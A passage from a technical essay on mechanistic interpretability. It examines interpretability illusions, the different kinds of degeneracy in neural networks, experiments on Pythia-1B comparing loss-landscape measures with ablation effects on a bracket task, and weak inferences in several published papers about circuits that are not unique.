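h1 = x, h2 = 0, h3 = x

output = 2·h2 + h3 = x

The signal reaches the output only through h3. Suppose the network runs on x = 1, and a researcher replaces the sum h1 + h2 with −1, its value for x = −1, while keeping h3 and the difference h1 − h2 fixed. This makes h1 = 0 and h2 = −1, so the output is −2 + 1 = −1, the same as for x = −1. The intervention makes the sum appear to carry the signal, even though h1 never affects the output and h2 is zero for every input. It uses information from h1 to activate h2, a route to the output that the network itself does not use. Makelov and colleagues reported this effect in language models on indirect object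 identification and factual recall. The misleading mappings in *Parasite Features* combine directions in the same way.

Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied in 2024 that this definition of an illusion also covers intuitive explanations. In the example, h3 corresponds to the direction (0, 0, 1), which is the sum of two perpendicular vectors:

(1/3, −1/3, 2/3) + (−1/3, 1/3, 1/3)

Activity along (1/3, −1/3, 2/3) varies with x, but moving along this direction does not change the output. Moving along (−1/3, 1/3, 1/3) does change the output, but activity along it is zero for every x. By the definition, h3 would therefore be an illusion too. They also argued that the illusions reported in real models resulted from how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their interventions.

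Ablating single neurons does separate the two explanations. Setting h1 or h2 to zero changes nothing, while setting h3 to zero removes the signal. But this test relies on the assumption that neurons are the natural units of the network, which is reasonable where an activation function acts on each neuron separately but harder to justify in the residual stream, which has no such function.

The difference can matter even to someone who only wants to control the network. Swapping h1 + h2 between inputs initially controls the output as well as swapping h3 does. But if an engineer prunes h1, which has no effect on the output, h1 + h2 becomes always zero, so swapping it no longer does anything. The network still computes the same function, and swapping h3 still works.

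Joshi and colleagues make a similar argument about practical tasks in general. Success on a test task supports a broader conclusion only if it rules out explanations that would also succeed on the test but fail at the real goal. They cite edits to a model's knowledge that stop working when someone rephrases the question, and classifiers of internal activity that fail on new kinds of data. They compare the problem to two iron filings that look and weigh the same until someone brings a magnet near and finds that only one is magnetised.

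Not every purpose requires a unique explanation. For a linear classifier that sorts a model's internal activity into two classes, any invertible linear change of coordinates is acceptable, because it preserves whether a straight boundary can separate the classes. Steering a model towards a concept may require only the group of directions that represents the concept, while editing a particular piece of knowledge requires the individual directions within such a group. Two explanations that disagree only about those individual directions could therefore be interchangeable for steering but rivals for editing.

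## Which conclusions carry over from one kind of degeneracy to another

Evidence for one kind of degeneracy sometimes answers a question about another. For example, a continuous symmetry of the weights makes the loss flat in some directions. Many similar inferences fail, and very small networks can show why.

### Inferences that hold

Suppose a continuous parameter symmetry moves the weights along a curve w(s) that starts at the trained weights, w(0) = w*. The network's function stays the same along the curve, so any loss that depends only on the outputs does too. At a minimum the gradient is zero, and differentiating L(w(s)) twice at s = 0 gives

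vᵀHv = 0

where H is the Hessian and v is the direction in which the curve leaves w*. Continuous symmetries therefore produce loss-landscape degeneracy wherever they move the weights. Permutations don't, because they only jump between separate points. A weight-decay penalty can also remove the flatness, since rescaling a neuron changes the sum of squared weights.

A loss can be flat on particular data without any weight symmetry, so a flat loss does not imply a symmetry. *Beyond Structural Symmetries* (2026) distinguishes an architecture's structural symmetries from approximate, data-dependent and local ones, which need not preserve the function on all inputs.

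When two neurons are exact duplicates, shifting output weight from one to the other gives a continuous family of weight settings that compute the same function. If the neurons have slightly different values h and h′, shifting an amount δ changes the output by δ(h − h′). The behavioural loss is then δ² times the average of (h − h′)², so it is nearly flat in this direction if the neurons are nearly equal.

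Functional redundancy can make a circuit search ambiguous. Suppose a network passes its test with either component A or component B deleted, but fails with both deleted, and that deleting more parts never restores a lost ability. Then every working circuit contains A or B, and at least one minimal circuit lacks A while another lacks B. The assumption about further deletions can fail, because deleting a component can restore an ability if the component was cancelling something useful.

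In *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) point out that changing a component's weights affects the rest of the network only through the component's output. Recording the altered output and patching it into the original network therefore reproduces the altered network's predictions exactly. So if no change to a component's output can affect the predictions, no change to its weights can either.

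The converse fails here too, because the loss can be flat in a neuron's weights even when changing the neuron's value would change the network's output. If we add the neuron relu(−x − y − 1) to the XOR network with an output weight of −2, it is zero on all four binary inputs and stays zero when its weights change slightly, so the loss is flat in all its weights. Yet replacing its value with 1 changes the network's output by −2.

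### Inferences that fail

*Equivalent weight settings do not make a fixed network's circuit ambiguous.* The textbook XOR network has infinitely many equivalent weight settings, but only one of its 64 subgraphs computes XOR. A circuit search examines the subgraphs of one trained network, so other networks that compute the same function do not add candidates.

Differences between separately trained networks are no better as evidence. *Degeneracy along the sensorimotor hierarchy* (2026) notes that measures of such differences, like those Huang and Rajan used, describe a population and do not apply to a single network. It warns against measuring dispersion and calling it degeneracy. Different weights also do not always produce different activity. Theiss and colleagues write that many weight settings, "and therefore distinct patterns of neural activity", can support one function. That inference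 holds for some changes to the weights, but dividing an output weight differently between duplicate neurons leaves the activity of every hidden neuron unchanged.

*Flat directions do not imply functional redundancy.* The input weights of an unused third neuron in the XOR network can change without affecting the loss, but the neuron cannot replace h1 or h2. A low learning coefficient can therefore reflect unused parts rather than parts that can replace one another.

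Redundancy can even change along a flat direction. In the XOR network with the backup neuron k = relu(x + y − 1 − h2), let c be k's output weight:

output = h1 − 2·h2 + c·k

While h2 is intact, k is zero for every input, so c has no effect on the function. If a researcher sets h2 to zero, the output on (1, 1) becomes 2 + c. With c = −2, k replaces h2 perfectly, but with c = 0 it does nothing. Two networks with the same architecture and the same function can therefore differ in whether they have a backup. Ji and colleagues note more generally that two implementations can have identical outputs until someone intervenes inside them.

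*Functional redundancy does not imply flat directions.* Suppose component A outputs 2 on the first input and 3 on the second, and component B outputs 3 and then 2. The network adds the two outputs to get its logit and outputs "yes" if the logit exceeds 1.

| Components present | Logit on input 1 | Logit on input 2 | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 5 | 5 | yes, yes |
| A only | 2 | 3 | yes, yes |
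| B only | 3 | 2 | yes, yes |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | no, no |

Either component is enough for the right answers. But if their output weights change from 1 to 1 + p and 1 + q, the logits change by 2p + 3q and 3p + 2q. Both changes are zero only if p and q are zero. The behavioural loss is

½(2p + 3q)² + ½(3p + 2q)²

which rises quadratically in every direction. The coefficient for the two output weights is therefore 1, the same as for two weights in a regular model. A loss that counted only wrong answers would be flat here, since small changes to the weights leave the answers the same.

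In other cases redundancy does flatten the loss. Ji and colleagues give the example f = a + b − ab at a = b = 1. Setting either number to zero leaves f at 1, but setting both to zero makes it 0. With u = a − 1 and v = b − 1, f equals 1 − uv, so the squared error for a target of 1 is u²v². The loss is flat when only one number changes, because the other keeps the output at 1. In the threshold example, the logit still changes with the surplus, and only the final yes-or-no decision stays the same.

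*The number of constrained directions does not measure causal importance.* In another of their examples, a model's output is normally distributed with mean sθ and variance 1, and θ is 1 after training. The loss relative to the trained model is ½s²(θ − 1)², so the coefficient is 1/2 for every positive s. But setting θ to zero raises the loss by s²/2, which is 0.005 for s = 0.1 and 50 for s = 10.

*A component can have no measured effect even though its weights matter.* If a component always writes the same value at a given position in the text, replacing that value with the average for the position changes nothing, but changing the component's weights might. Ji and colleagues found something close to this in the first layer of Pythia-1B, on a task of choosing the right closing bracket. In the intact model, the right bracket's logit exceeded a wrong one's by 3.56. Setting the outputs of all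 eight attention heads in the layer to zero reduced this gap by 1.78, whereas replacing them with position averages reduced it by only 0.14.

*A network without duplicates can have more than one acceptable interpretation.* The textbook XOR network has no duplicate neurons and only one working circuit, but we can interpret h1 as either OR or XOR if we require only consistency on the four ordinary inputs. Conversely, two minimal circuits can carry out the same algorithm, as in the network with two full-strength copies of h2.

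### Loss geometry and causal effects in Pythia-1B

The counterexamples rule out a general law, but trained networks might still follow a pattern. Ji and colleagues tested whether ablating components with more tightly constrained weights has larger effects. They studied Pythia-1B, a model with 128 attention heads and 16 MLP layers, at all 154 public checkpoints from its training.

The bracket task was suitable because it has a known algorithm, which keeps a stack of the brackets that are still open. The fully trained model chose the right closing bracket at 59.5% of the scored positions. In most of its errors, it chose an opening bracket instead, which was usually a legal continuation.

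Ji and colleagues first identified 26 components as a circuit using interventions alone. As a check, they removed the directions that represented the stack from the outputs of the components that write it. Accuracy fell from 61.4% to 14.8%, while removing random sets of the same number of directions left it between 58.4% and 62.6%.

They then measured how far small changes to each component's weights moved the predictions away from those of the same checkpoint. This is a form of behavioural loss. From it they calculated three quantities:

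- The *Fisher trace* is proportional to the average rise in the loss for random changes to the component's weights.
- The *count of constrained directions* estimates the learning coefficient at a chosen loss scale. Strongly curved directions contribute about ½ and flat ones nothing.
- The *gain Fisher* measures how sharply the loss curves when the component's whole output is multiplied by 1 + g, for small g.

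They compared changes in these quantities between neighbouring checkpoints with changes in the effect of zeroing the component's output. The table gives median partial rank correlations over the 144 components, adjusted for the loss of the intact model, the size of the weights and the training step. The last two rows are also adjusted for the Fisher trace.

| Quantity | With the component's own ablation effect | With the model-wide median ablation effect | With a random other component's effect |
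|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher trace | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.26 |
| Count of constrained directions | 0.40 | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| Gain Fisher | 0.97 | 0.12 | 0.03 |

A component's Fisher trace and its ablation effect tend to change together, with a correlation of 0.51, but the correlation between their levels was only 0.15. Most of the 0.51 reflects a trend shared by the whole model, because a component's trace is about as closely related to the typical ablation effect in the model as to the component's own. Some of the link is specific to components, since for 82% of them the trace matched their own effect better than that of a typical other component.

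The count is more specific, but it works least well inside the circuit, where it would be most useful. The correlation was 0.09 for the 26 components inside the circuit and 0.47 for the 118 outside it. Ji and colleagues explain that a circuit component's effect grows along directions that are already constrained. The same happens in the model with mean sθ, where raising s increases the effect of ablation but leaves the number of constrained directions at one.

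Setting g to −1 is the ablation itself, which makes the gain Fisher's correlation of 0.97 less surprising. The result mainly shows that slightly weakening a component predicts the effect of removing it. It provides little evidence about the component's individual weights. Once Ji and colleagues adjusted for the gain Fisher, the correlation for the Fisher trace fell from 0.51 to 0.07.

The gain Fisher does have an advantage over the trace, which depends on how the researcher scales the weights. Changing the basis inside an attention head doesn't affect the gain Fisher, because the head's output stays the same. At the final checkpoint, the estimated coefficient had a correlation of 0.64 with the ablation effect across components when the weight changes were proportional to the typical size of each weight matrix. The correlation was 0.86 when all weights changed by the same typical amount, although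 the overall size of the changes also differed.

The correlation of 0.64 fell to 0.16 on brackets in natural text, where the study had not identified the circuit and had only 177 positions to score. So even within one trained model, the link depends on the inputs and the choice of units. The study covers one model and one artificial task, though a second set of bracket strings gave similar results.

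We can also use the eight heads in the first layer to test whether loss geometry reveals redundancy. At three checkpoints, Ji and colleagues estimated one coefficient for all eight heads together and one for each head separately. If the heads constrain the output in overlapping ways, the joint coefficient is lower than the sum of the separate ones.

| Training step | Fall in the right bracket's lead without all eight heads | Sum of the falls without each head | Joint coefficient divided by the sum |
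|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 1.38 | −0.08 | 0.983 |
| 32,000 | 2.80 | 0.08 | 0.979 |
| 143,000 | 1.56 | 1.33 | 0.942 |

At step 32,000 the heads look highly redundant, because removing any one has little effect but removing all of them has a large effect. By the end of training, the single effects nearly add up to the joint effect, so the heads look less redundant. But their overlap in the loss geometry is greatest at the end. There are only three checkpoints, and the first two ratios are within two standard errors of 1, but these figures don't support inferring redundancy from the geometry. Ji and colleagues say that joint coefficients and joint ablations measure different aspects of a group.

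They also report that the sum of the heads' Fisher traces correlated with the sum of their single ablation effects (0.71) but not with their joint ablation effect (0.03). The gap is partly due to measuring the single effects by the divergence between predictions and the joint effect by the right bracket's lead. When both are measured by the lead, the correlations are 0.22 and 0.03, and their confidence intervals overlap.

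### Whether earlier sampling stayed near the solution

Ji and colleagues also criticise the usual way of estimating the learning coefficient in models of this size. The estimate should describe weights near the trained ones, so they checked whether SGLD, the standard sampling method, stayed among weights that give nearly the same predictions as the trained ones. Among other limits, accuracy could change by at most two percentage points.

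They ran two chains for each of 24 pairings of a checkpoint with either a component or the whole model, using standard settings from a software library. None of the 48 chains ended inside the permitted region at any setting. The weights had typically moved by three to seven times their usual size. With the smaller of two step sizes, most estimates were negative because the chains had in effect trained the model further on the test data.

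In an earlier sweep that gave the loss much less weight, the chains strayed further. For the full model at the last checkpoint, the average loss on closing brackets rose from 1.38 to 10.56, close to the 10.83 that uniform guessing over the vocabulary would give. To keep the chains in the region, the strength of the pull towards the trained weights had to be about 700,000, compared with 100 in the library settings. With a pull that strong, the samples reflect the pull and hardly depend on the loss.

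Ji and colleagues therefore imposed the region directly, by drawing random changes to the weights and discarding those that altered the predictions too much. For changes of about 2.5% of the weights' typical size, a quadratic approximation matched the average loss to within 0.04%. The count of constrained directions rose without levelling off as they included flatter directions. This supports the earlier objection that such estimates depend on the chosen loss scale and do not give a single exact coefficient.

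The earlier sweep's estimates came from samples outside the region, but they still tracked the model's growing ability to represent the distance to the last open bracket. The correlation was 0.46, which none of the local measures matched. However, these estimates reflect how the model responds to large disruptions, so they are poor evidence of degeneracy near its trained weights. This criticism applies to plain SGLD on this model and task, and variants that adapt the step size need to be checked separately.

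### Three published inferences

Several papers go from a claim about one kind of degeneracy to a claim about another within a sentence or two. The argument in each passage below becomes valid with an extra premise, but that premise needs evidence.

Bayat Makou and colleagues ask why a search for circuits in one trained model returns different answers. They conclude that greedy pruning must select which edges to keep, and that small differences in word frequency can change the selection. They base this on two statements. The first is that single edges can be dispensable because the computation can take redundant or compensatory routes, which is relevant because it concerns the fixed network under study. The second, citing Bushnaq and colleagues, is that "many parameterizations can implement the same function", which concerns other weight settings that the search never examines.

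The second statement helps only if some of the equivalent weight settings correspond to subgraphs of the trained network. This can happen in the XOR network, because deleting an edge means setting a weight to zero. But a rescaled version of the network is not a subgraph of the original. The circuits in the word-frequency study don't easily meet this condition either, because the search replaced deleted values with values from another prompt. The explanation doesn't need the second statement, since redundant routes, or many edges of similar importance, are enough to make pruning arbitrary. The repeated searches also showed directly that pruning was unstable.

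Bayat Makou and colleagues credit Bushnaq and colleagues with showing that "mechanistically distinct" weight settings can reach equal loss. But Bushnaq and colleagues use the behavioural loss to exclude settings that compute different functions, and they hope that removing the remaining free directions will reveal one underlying computation. Calling the settings mechanistically distinct requires comparing their mechanisms separately. Later in their review of related work, Bayat Makou and colleagues do distinguish their own finding from loss-landscape degeneracy.

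Chen and colleagues argue that a task should have several circuits because the number of "valid computation subgraphs" grows combinatorially with a model's depth and width, making it increasingly unlikely that a single sparse mechanism accounts for the task alone. If "valid" means only that a subgraph is a legal part of the model, they are right about the growth, but it doesn't show how many subgraphs perform the task. If "valid" means that the subgraph performs the task, they are assuming what they need to explain.

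A simple counterexample is a network that must output the exact sum of its inputs, each arriving along its own edge. With 20 inputs it has 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 subgraphs, and only the complete one gives the right sum for every set of input values. Each added input doubles the number of subgraphs but never produces a second working circuit. The inference holds only if the share of working subgraphs shrinks more slowly than the total grows. The theorem does not establish this, because it assumes that suitable alternatives exist.

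Chen and colleagues conclude that explanations of language models are "inherently non-canonical". That conclusion requires more than finding several circuits. Either the circuits must carry out different algorithms or their location must be part of the explanation, and stricter tests must be unable to choose between them. The evidence better supports their more modest claim that a discovered circuit can be causally relevant without being the only mechanism for the task.

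Adam and colleagues observe that many weights implement the same function or achieve the same loss, and infer that properties specific to the trained weights may be arbitrary details irrelevant to the network's behaviour. This follows for properties that vary among weights with the same function, but equal loss alone is not enough. In the one-weight model with outputs cos θ and sin θ, for instance, the average loss is the same for every θ, but θ determines which example has the larger error. The inference holds for weights with equal loss only if they also give equal outputs on the inputs that matter.

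The example Adam and colleagues give is sound, because rescaling ReLU neurons preserves the function everywhere. The size of a single weight or gradient can therefore be misleading, as Kim's pruning experiments also showed. The method Adam and colleagues propose depends on the fact that weights with equal loss can compute different functions. If all the sampled weights computed the same function, the loss on each input would not vary and every entry in the loss kernel would be zero.

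### Questions for any claim that a mechanism "is not unique"

*ApproxBrain* (2026) shows how to examine such a claim, using a neural model whose wiring follows a connectome, a map of the connections between real neurons. A published circuit in this model needs interneuron 1167, but new searches found two other sets of neurons that could nearly perform the task without it.

1. *What varies: the weights, the parts of one network, or the explanation?* Here it is the set of neurons that the researchers keep in one fixed system. Equivalent weights elsewhere would not be relevant evidence.

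2. *What stays the same, on which inputs, and how closely?* The researchers scored task performance on 32 held-out samples. The two alternatives had degradation scores of 0.078 and 0.090. With a limit of 0.05, both fail, and the published circuit is the only one of its size found to pass. With a limit of 0.10, all three pass. The mechanism therefore looks unique or not depending on the tolerance.

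3. *Could the search or the analyst's choices explain the difference?* The alternatives came from searches with different random seeds, so the search does not settle on one answer. Scoring them on the same samples makes the comparison fair, but repeated searches would show how often each set appears.

4. *Can the alternatives replace one another in the intact network?* Removing interneuron 1167 from the published circuit raises the degradation to 0.912, and putting neuron 86 in its place lowers it to 0.078. Neuron 86 can therefore do most of the job within this reduced circuit. To test for redundancy in the full system, the researchers would need to ablate the two neurons there, separately and together.

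5. *Do the alternatives support explanations that cannot both be true?* Exchanging one neuron for another changes where part of the computation takes place, but not necessarily the algorithm. The results support the claim that at least three sets of neurons are sufficient at a tolerance of 0.10. To claim that the system has several mechanisms, a researcher would also have to show that these sets compute the answer in different ways.
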